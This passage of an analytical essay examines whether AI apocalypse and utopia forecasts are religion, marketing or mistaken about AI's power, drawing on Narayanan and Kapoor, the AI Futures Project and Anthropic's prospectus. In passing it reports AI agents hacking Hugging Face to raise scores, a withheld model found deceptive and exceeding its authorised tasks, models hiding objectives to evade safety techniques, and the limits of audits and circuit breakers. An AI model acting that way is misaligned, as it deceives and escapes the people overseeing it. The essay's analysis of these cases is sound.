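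Cegłowski is much less patient with the fear of superintelligence. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) quotes him calling it "Religion 2.0" and saying that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment". A lack of experiments would be a better reason for distrust than any resemblance to scripture. His claim about experiments was largely fair in 2016. Researchers can now study real AI agents that break out of tests and deceive scoring programs, though they still can't experiment on a superintelligence.

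A belief's origins do matter when people can't check it themselves. Yudkowsky's post *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Someone who can't judge its suggested move can still trust the move because they know how Deep Blue searches, but they would stop trusting it if they learned that the move was chosen at random. In a passage that (Roughly) Daily (2023) reprints, Cegłowski raises a similar doubt when he asks whether the "freakishly smart" people who believe in superintelligence are right, or whether very smart minds are just vulnerable to this kind of religious conversion.

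A little probability shows how far such a doubt can go. Let a be the chance that these people would be convinced if AI really were going to be overwhelmingly powerful, and b the chance that they would be convinced if it weren't. Learning that they are convinced should change a listener's odds like this:

new odds = old odds × a / b

Suppose the listener starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If a is nine times b, the odds become even and the probability rises to 50%. Now suppose the listener discovers that the believers longed for immortality so much that they would have been convinced either way. Then a equals b, and the probability falls back to 10%. It falls no further because the discovery cancels the support that the believers' conviction had provided but isn't evidence that AI will be weak.

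Finding a religious motive behind the forecasts doesn't weaken evidence that is independent of anyone's conviction. Measurements of what AI can do are just as good if the person taking them hopes to live forever. The finding does reduce the credibility of the untested parts of the forecasts, such as AI takeover and the end of death, which are also the parts that sound most religious. Anyone who accepted those parts because believers vouched for them now has reason to ask for an argument they can check.

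The same skepticism applies to the critics. Lanier admits that his refusal to give computers the moral standing of people ultimately rests on "my particular faith", and the idea that humans are unique also has religious roots. Torres grew up evangelical, became a transhumanist to fill "a religion-shaped hole" and is now an "ardent apostate". Torres also believes that any attempt to build the techno-utopia will end in human extinction, which is itself an apocalyptic forecast.

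### Telling a forecast from a prophecy

A more useful test is whether people allow for being wrong by giving dates, saying what would refute them, and changing their minds after a mistake.

Giving a date isn't enough to distinguish a forecast from religious prophecy. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, some decided that the date was right and that the event had taken place in heaven.

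Religious groups can also make testable claims. Geraci and Robinson describe the Panacea Society, which waited for Jesus in Bedford, England. Its members believed that a sealed box contained the secrets of eternal peace, and they wanted England's bishops to open it. The bishops never came, so this belief was never tested. But the society also mailed thousands of people squares of linen that were supposed to turn tap water into a cure for all ills, and it asked the recipients to report back.

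The table applies the three questions to one text from each camp.

| | Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Kurzweil's reply to Lanier (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | None for the disaster | Hardware equal to a brain for $1,000 by 2020, the software around 2030, the singularity perhaps in 2040 or 2050 |
| What would refute it | Somebody builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods and people survive | He doesn't say, but missed dates or a lasting slowdown would count against him |
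| Revision after error | Yudkowsky gave up his belief that superintelligence would be good | He has kept his main dates |

A conditional warning doesn't need a date, since people might never build what it warns about. But the decisive test of Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast comes too late, because if they are right, nobody will survive to record the result. They need predictions about weaker systems, and their argument implies one, which is that training will produce behaviour nobody intended. The incidents of 2026 fit that prediction.

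But the two also hold that good behaviour in a weak system proves little. Good behaviour must count against the theory if bad behaviour counts for it. A reader might give the theory a 50% chance, and expect to see misbehaviour with 90% probability if it is true and 60% if it is false. Seeing misbehaviour would then raise the theory's chance to 60%, and seeing none would lower it to 20%. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer for The Argument accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone, but wishes the book had done more to spell out and defend some of its other assumptions.

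Yudkowsky was better at revising his views than Miller's followers, who kept their conclusion and found a new explanation. He gave up a conclusion he had built his career on, but he still believed in AI's power after his plan to have superintelligence by 2010 failed.

Kurzweil's reply is much more openly religious. He describes evolution as moving in "a spiritual direction", towards the unlimited intelligence, beauty and love that people attribute to God. His reply is also much easier to check. His date of 2020 for the hardware was wrong. He called it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. About five years remain, and nobody has them. He has kept his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 even though AI has advanced by a different route from the one he stressed. That is defensible because he wrote in 2001 that copying the brain wasn't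 the only way, but a forecast that allows for any route is harder to refute.

Sceptics should face the same questions. Geraci reports that most contributors to a 2008 special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum thought a computer equal to the human brain was at least centuries away. That is also a prediction about timing, and it looks less likely to be right now than it did then.

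Vinge's essay, which Farrell treats as the source of both cults, passes the test better than either text in the table, because Vinge gives a deadline and says what would show that his forecast had failed. If 2030 passes without a singularity, his readers can admit the mistake or, like Miller's followers, explain it away.

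## The charge that both messages are advertising

Other critics think money explains the two forecasts better than religion does. A company that promises to cure cancer is plainly advertising. These critics say it is also advertising when it warns that its product could kill everyone, because investors and customers take the warning to mean that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

### Criti-hype

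Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021. Richard Seymour explains in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that Vinsel defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such critics believe the sellers' claims about a technology's power and present that power as a threat.

After 2016, for example, many people said that Cambridge Analytica, a company that used Facebook data to target voters, had swung both the Brexit referendum and Trump's election. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* cites the journalist Joseph Bernstein's reply that such alarm "supports Facebook's sales pitch". If a few targeted adverts can decide an election, they can presumably also sell products.

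Vinsel faults critics more than companies. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he scolds academics for studying hyped new technologies that hardly anyone uses yet instead of the ones hurting people now. Writers on AI have since applied his word "criti-hype" to the companies' own warnings. Techdirt quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote that "scaring off customers isn't a concern" for a business that sells fearsome power.

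In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport calls the practice "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The announcement would be absurd and would sell no trucks. But a truck's tendency to catch fire is of no use to its owner, whereas an AI that could outwit an army could probably also run a factory. Many of the capabilities that make AI dangerous also make it useful, so a warning about AI can also be a boast.

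### Four claims in one accusation

People who call the warnings advertising may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Warnings make AI seem more powerful, and so more valuable | Comparisons of buyers or investors who heard the warnings with similar ones who didn't |
| Companies intend this | Internal documents, testimony, or behaviour that sincere fear can't explain |
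| Warnings draw attention away from present harms | Measurements of what the public, journalists and lawmakers attend to |
| The danger is unreal | Evidence about what AI can do and whether people can control it |

A sincere warning could make a company rich, and a cynical one could be true.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna come close to making all four claims in their book *The AI Con* (2025). Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes them as writing that for some people who sign statements about AI risk, including Musk and Altman, the danger is "a splashy way to hype their power" and attract investment. They acknowledge that other signatories are genuinely worried, but they also write, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster."

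In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema magazine, December 2025), O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, focuses on intention and distraction. He calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". In his view, executives who warn of extinction present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires enormous investment and little regulation.

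Seymour and Ball, two critics who wrote in autumn 2026, are less sure that anyone is lying. Both were responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still works there, supported him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Seymour doesn't doubt that the two men believe what they say. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of its own genius, so successfully that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". If he is right, the warnings may work as advertising even though the people promoting the myth believe it.

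### Do warnings make AI look more powerful?

The best evidence comes from an experiment on a different question, whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

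The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. This slightly supports the claim about perceived power, but the question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so people who only came to think disaster more likely would also have given higher ratings. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. Thinking that AI could cause a catastrophe also doesn't necessarily make a reader keener to buy it.

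No study seems to have tested whether extinction warnings make investors value AI companies more highly. The closest, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026), sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk by subject and checked whether shares more sensitive to each kind of news earned different returns. Only news about misinformation had a reliable effect. A portfolio that bought the most sensitive shares and sold the least sensitive earned about half a per cent a month more than standard models of returns predict. Shen thinks this is because these articles were largely about regulation. None of the four subjects tested was the failure of AI systems themselves, so the study can't show how investors react to talk of extinction.

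When Anthropic sold shares in November 2026, it warned investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Investors still paid $81.3 billion for the shares, which closed their first day 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The warning didn't frighten investors away, but they may have ignored it and bought because of Anthropic's growing revenue. Testing whether the warning helped the sale would require a similar company that sold shares without one.

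Historical evidence has the same weakness. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion while talk of extinction was spreading. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) argues that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but readers can judge the argument without trusting the institute. Warnings did help bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, as their founders' careers show. This is evidence that warnings can attract founders and a few early backers, but it doesn't show that they move markets.

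### Do companies intend it?

At least one company has used the fear of AI in an advert. In a Super Bowl commercial for Amazon's Alexa+ assistant, the actor Chris Hemsworth worries that it will murder him, and the ad shows it killing him in several ways. Amazon evidently didn't expect the idea to put people off, but it was making fun of the fear rather than encouraging it.

Executives' serious writing is harder to interpret. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, labelling sentences that expressed trust or distrust in the idea that technology is the best answer to social problems. The executives differed widely, but trust in technology generally increased after ChatGPT appeared. Pérez-Urbina also found that executives often raised a risk only to introduce more technology as the remedy. A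 salesman might well write this way, but so might an engineer who honestly believed that a better design would remove the danger. Pérez-Urbina makes no claims about how the texts affect their readers.

Anthropic's prospectus contains both kinds of writing. US law requires companies selling shares to the public to disclose their risks, and lawyers have good reason to list too many, because investors may sue over an omitted danger. Anthropic's list runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). This caution is weak evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship. The founders' letter to investors is more revealing, because they could write what they liked in it. They write that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself" and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026,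 *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They say they founded Anthropic largely to help the world gain the benefits and avoid the dangers. The danger is plainly part of the letter's case for buying the shares, whether or not the founders believe in it.

Some behaviour fits the advertising theory badly. Swoboda and colleagues note that whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning the authorities about safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to think its products were dangerous would have little reason to do that, though it might want to choose which dangers people heard about.

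If talk of danger were such good marketing, one might also expect more companies to try it. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examined what the world's 1,000 largest companies say publicly about the risks of AI and estimated that 62% acknowledge none. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledge the most. This could be because warnings help to sell AI, but it could also be because the people who build a technology know most about what can go wrong with it. The companies as a whole rarely mentioned misalignment.

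### Do warnings distract people from present harms?

O'Sullivan's examples of present harm include Amazon warehouse workers, whose handheld devices dictate their movements and time their breaks, and the badly paid people who look at images of child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them out. He argues that such people are overlooked when discussion focuses on extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this in their readers. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, than existential ones. In the second study, those who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The larger third study found no such effect.

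These answers came from people who had just read a few headlines, while the critics worry mostly about institutions. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Public opinion may not be the best place to look for those effects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that most people favour strong regulation of AI but rank the issue low among their concerns, and that elites and institutions largely decide policy on such issues.

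The evidence about governments is mixed, and both sides cite President Biden's executive order on AI. Swoboda and colleagues observe that it dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan replies, in effect, that it mentioned such things but reserved its most forceful requirements for very large models and future systems. Both descriptions are accurate. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the distraction theory predicts. However, Britain set up a government taskforce to study extreme risks, and the experts and money it used might have gone to something else.

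Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), of the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, say that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" but that they take long-term risks seriously. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and to believe it when it is wrong. Warnings of extinction could add to this problem if they make today's systems sound more capable than they are, but so could promises of abundance.

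### Who was warning before there was anything to sell?

Samuel Butler, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener all warned about machines taking control before any AI company existed, so the companies can't have invented the idea. The subtitle of Ball's article therefore goes too far in calling it "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Ball mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, neither of which came from the industry.

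O'Sullivan traces the idea back through Yudkowsky and Good to the 1950s, but argues that it spread because effective altruism, a rich movement, paid for research and placed its supporters in companies and government. An old idea can become popular because it suits somebody, but money can also help a true idea spread, as when a foundation pays for research on malaria.

Many of the people who warn about AI have none to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and the *Statement on AI Risk* has many academic signatories. Bender and Hanna respond that researchers can profit from fear too. They say that Malo Bourgon, for example, gains funding for MIRI, the research centre he runs. That gives him a reason to exaggerate the danger, as any charity has a reason to exaggerate the problem it works on, but not to make AI attractive to investors. MIRI wants the companies to stop.

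The writer Adam Becker makes a better version of the charge, one that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Religion News Service quotes him as saying that people who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as those who predict salvation. A warning can help AI companies even if the person giving it hopes to shut them down.

### Costly acts

Whether companies give anything up is a fairer test of their sincerity than what they say. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that a newcomer hears chief executives say their technology might destroy the world, sees them build it, and concludes that they are either "complete psychopaths" or don't believe it. They may instead expect somebody worse to build it if they don't. Seymour makes the same point when he writes that for these companies "the risk is the justification". But that belief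 is also very convenient for anyone who wants to build AI anyway.

An act is stronger evidence of a company's sincerity when an insincere company would be less likely to do it. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a company means its warnings. If a sincere company has a 90% chance of signing a statement about extinction and an insincere one has an 80% chance, a signature raises the probability of sincerity only from 50% to 53%. If the chances of a more expensive act are 80% and 20%, that act raises the probability from 50% to 80%.

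In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* had found that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Holding back a finished model costs money, and rivals were releasing theirs, though the delay was short because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But a deceptive agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. A company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. The episode is therefore moderate evidence that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously, and very little evidence about whether it expects extinction.

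Individual employees have sometimes sacrificed more, as Coxon did when he gave up his job. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. AI companies usually pay their staff partly in shares, so slower progress could make many signatories poorer. But developing the tools would not commit anyone to using them, and signing a letter with more than a thousand others is much safer than resigning.

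Amodei has gone further than most chief executives. He called for a slowdown in September 2026, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out what a law might contain. Frontier companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators on site. The government could block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but binding rules would constrain Anthropic more than another essay would, because a later chief executive couldn't quietly drop them.

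### Who gains from the rules?

David Sacks, the investor and adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Leading companies can gain even from rules that cost them money if the rules burden their rivals more. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. A compulsory waiting period for all developers would slow the leaders' rivals as well as the leaders.

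This is a serious objection, and it explains why competitors such as Altman and Amodei might agree so readily. Lawmakers can weaken the objection by applying the rules only to the largest developers, though a growing company would still become subject to them just as it began to compete. A waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because a company that is far ahead in automating its own research has the most to lose from waiting. Its lead would otherwise grow fastest during that period. Sacks and other accelerationists have interests too, since investors in AI can lose money when regulation slows it down.

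Anthropic's private lobbying gives the sceptics better evidence than its public proposals do. In October 2026, between Amodei's two public calls, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already under discussion. The leaked bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be hard to prove before anything had gone wrong. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

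Someone who feared a takeover within a few years might still propose a weak bill, because a strong one might never pass. But Congress already had a stronger bill before it, which makes that defence less convincing. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation and the safety advocates think it wants too little, but both complaints could apply to the same law. It could be expensive enough to discourage newcomers, too weak to stop the leading companies and broad enough to override stricter state laws. Comparing the revised bill with Amodei's November proposals would help show which kind of law Anthropic wants.

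### What a motive can show

Drug companies profit from the true claim that high blood pressure can kill people, and tobacco companies profited from the false claim that smoking was harmless. In both cases the profit motive was a good reason to look for other evidence, and medical research settled the question.

Seymour also offers an argument that doesn't depend on motives. He writes that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does, and that what people call its goals are only regular patterns in its output, which can't cause it to develop further goals such as staying switched on. If he were right, the danger would be unreal even if the warnings were sincere. But a thermostat with a broken sensor can overheat a house without having any goals. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face because doing so helped them towards a high score. That falls far short of a plan to exterminate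 humanity, but it shows that a trained system can take harmful intermediate steps whether or not it has internal goals.

The companies gain much more from convincing people that AI is powerful than from convincing customers that the companies can't control it. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". That disclosure is unlikely to help Anthropic sell software to a bank. In the earlier formulas' terms, a sceptical reader should therefore discount a company's statements about P more heavily than its admissions about C.

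Both forecasts assume that AI will become powerful enough to remake or end civilisation. Anyone who dismisses the warnings because AI companies profit from seeming powerful should therefore be just as suspicious of their promises to end disease and poverty, which are more obviously good for business. People can check what AI can already do by verifying its proofs, running its programs and timing it on tasks, but they can't yet check whether these abilities will add up to that much power. The companies' confidence deserves the least weight on that second question.

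## The case that AI will not be overwhelmingly powerful

An AI system's proof can show that it is good at mathematics, but not that such systems will ever be able to remake or end civilisation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI systems won't be able to do either for the foreseeable future. Like Brown and Duguid, who replied to Joy in 2000, they argue that people who study only the technology overlook the companies, laws and habits that determine what becomes of it.

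Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, don't predict that AI will stop improving. They expect its capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. Some people came round to their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned these readers that they might have misunderstood it. The argument has four steps:

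1. Better AI changes society only after companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around them, which takes decades.
2. Being capable is different from having power over the world.
3. In many tasks that matter, nothing could do much better than trained people with good tools.
4. People can therefore keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means.

### Methods, products and habits

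Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods, such as large language models, from the products that companies build with them, and both from the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example. The language model is the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to write simple apps, and in the last stage people have software made to fit their own needs.

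Electricity went through these stages slowly. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, it barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners who only installed electric power gained little. To gain more, they had to redesign the whole factory around the production line, then change how they hired and trained workers.

Progress is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself to play chess better than any human in a few hours, because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they needed more than two decades because each round of practice had to be safe enough for real roads. Test results can also overstate how well a system will work in practice. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool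 did well in the company's own tests, partly because it used a doctor's prescription of antibiotics as a clue, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

A survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor report that this raised labour productivity by somewhere between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range fit a simple rule:

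productivity gain = share of working hours × 25%

At that rate, a 10% gain would require people to use AI for 40% of their working hours. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to the economic effect unless one also knows how much they use AI.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious adopters, although the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, which they could do without their hospital buying anything or training anyone. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

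These figures count users rather than hours, so they have the same weakness as the 40%. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan hasn't changed how the hospital works. AI Futures Project's better point is that its story depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model the day it finishes training, however long hospitals take to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in a case against AI's power to end civilisation.

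### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them the power to change the planet's climate. On this view, AI is another tool, and asking how far it will surpass human intelligence is the wrong question because people will be using it.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared route to disaster as two steps: increasing capability gives AI systems power, and powerful systems then escape control. People who expect superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, hoping that powerful systems will have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. The Ezra Klein Show's interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), takes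 its title from the distinction between capability and power.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that the first link is weak. A capable employee often gains power because busy managers are glad to hand over decisions. If knowledge and tools made humans powerful, a system that produces both very quickly could make somebody very powerful, though not necessarily its owner.

Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, since intelligence isn't a single quantity. AI Futures Project responds by citing a half-joking 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either, so people may disagree about whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. The analogy rebuts the claim that superintelligence is meaningless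 but not the claim about power, because a pilot can control a jet despite being smaller than it.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues go further than Narayanan and Kapoor and call it a basic mistake to see large models as intelligent agents at all. They compare a model to writing, print or internet search because it gives people access to what others have already worked out. That described chatbots well, but it fits less well now that companies run thousands of AI agents together on problems nobody had solved.

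### How much room is there above the human level?

Machines easily beat people at chess because chess rewards very fast calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor think that few real tasks do. In many other tasks, most of the remaining error comes from chance, and they call this error "irreducible". Nobody, however intelligent, can correctly predict a fair coin toss more than half the time. If elections are partly like coin tosses, a superintelligence might forecast them only slightly better than a good human team.

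They made the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be exactly at human performance. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to be the best forecasters. Researchers then found superforecasters who beat the pundits, and later found that some ways of combining many people's forecasts beat individuals. Anyone who assumed that the best performance so far was the limit would have been wrong each time.

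Two recent results test the forecasting prediction. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a more direct test of the prediction, which compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

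The prediction has held so far. The gap was about as small in spring 2026 as in summer, which is roughly what we would expect from a ceiling, but two seasons are too few to tell a ceiling from a crossing point. Persuasion is harder to judge because nobody can ethically test whether a machine can persuade people to ruin themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in one well-known set of tests, the most people could lose was a £20 bonus, which they gave to charity.

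### Control by ordinary means

Narayanan and Kapoor think that debates about controlling AI focus too much on two extremes. One is to have a person approve every action, which loses most of the benefit or leads to the person approving actions without properly checking them. The other is to rely on the AI's own good values. Engineers already use many methods that fall between these extremes. An operator can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, give it access only to what its task requires, and install a circuit breaker that stops it when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of this kind of work, much as many factory workers now supervise machines.

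They also expect companies to want to keep AI under control, because unreliable AI is bad for business. The self-driving company Cruise, for example, put cars on the road more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. An AI would also have to prove reliable in small tasks before anyone trusted it with large ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner asked for them "as quickly as possible" would never get the chance to take over the world's factories.

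AI Futures Project accepts that such methods suit AI of roughly human ability, but compares using them against a much more capable AI to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Ordinary computer security works because criminals have limited time and money, but a determined state doesn't have those limits.

Each side's view of whether people can control AI therefore follows from its view of how capable AI will become. If AI never gets far beyond people who have AI to help them, circuit breakers and audits may be enough, so the fourth step of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends heavily on the third. The trial period is also less reassuring if a system can behave well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and note that better AI also helps people detect it. Before the July 2026 hack, OpenAI was supposed to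 have isolated its agents from one another, an ordinary safeguard of the kind they recommend, but the isolation failed.

### Rejecting both forecasts at once

Narayanan and Kapoor say that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species". They reject this view, which removes the support for both forecasts. In the earlier formulas, their position amounts to a very low P, which makes both abundance and catastrophe less likely, though they give no figure because they think nobody has a sound basis for such probabilities. The remaining risks are problems that earlier technologies also brought, such as inequality, surveillance, lost jobs and concentrated power, which they think are very serious but unlikely to end humanity.

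*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts people's views on two axes: how seriously they take AI's potential, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable AI and a changed society. Many AI chief executives take the potential seriously and largely ignore the obstacles. To the surprise of Kapoor and colleagues, some of the industry's strongest critics do the same.

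Their position has moved closer to the premise than the word "normal" suggests. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, presented at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said "We're not AI skeptics" and called AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, which meets Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. He therefore accepts much of the "remake" half of the power premise, provided that people do the remaking over decades, but he rejects the "end" half.

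Two responses to *AI as Normal Technology* object to its name. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that even the industrial revolution is too small a comparison. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed brains, and it is unclear where they would go once machines could do that work too. Narayanan answers that they would specify and supervise the machines' work, but this is convincing only while people supervise better than another AI would. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't mean they will stay gradual or that AI resembles earlier technologies.

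The two sides also disagree about what to do before anyone knows who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements ruled it out. They worry that restricting AI to a few trusted developers, as a precaution against superintelligence, would concentrate power and so worsen the dangers they consider real. AI Futures Project replies that in early 2020 many people also dismissed a Covid pandemic as speculative. The asteroid example supports both positions, since astronomers were right to take a 2% chance seriously and to keep measuring before any attempt to deflect it.

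### A history of inevitability

Some sceptics focus less on how AI works than on the long history of confident predictions about technology. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the question of whether AI will transform society comes before the question of whether it will help or harm, yet gets much less attention. They divide people into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, and weak ones consider it likely.

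Predictions of accelerating technological progress began well before computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general, which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983, ten years before his NASA essay, Vinge wrote that the singularity was coming and that the process leading to it was "not important". Kurzweil called it our destiny. Bostrom was more careful in 2009, when he made the outcome depend on present trends continuing and superintelligence being possible.

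Adams's mistake is a good reason to distrust anyone who treats one rising trend as a law of history. It counts heavily against the strong version but only slightly against Bostrom's, which allows for the trend to change.

Fisher and Severini conclude that the two camps differ mainly over three questions that technical expertise can't settle: whether something that isn't alive can be intelligent, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what shape technological progress takes over the long run. They quote Hinton as saying that optimists and pessimists differ in temperament, and that he is "mildly depressed". They also point out that believing powerful AI is inevitable can help bring it about, because people who are sure that somebody will build it hurry to be first.

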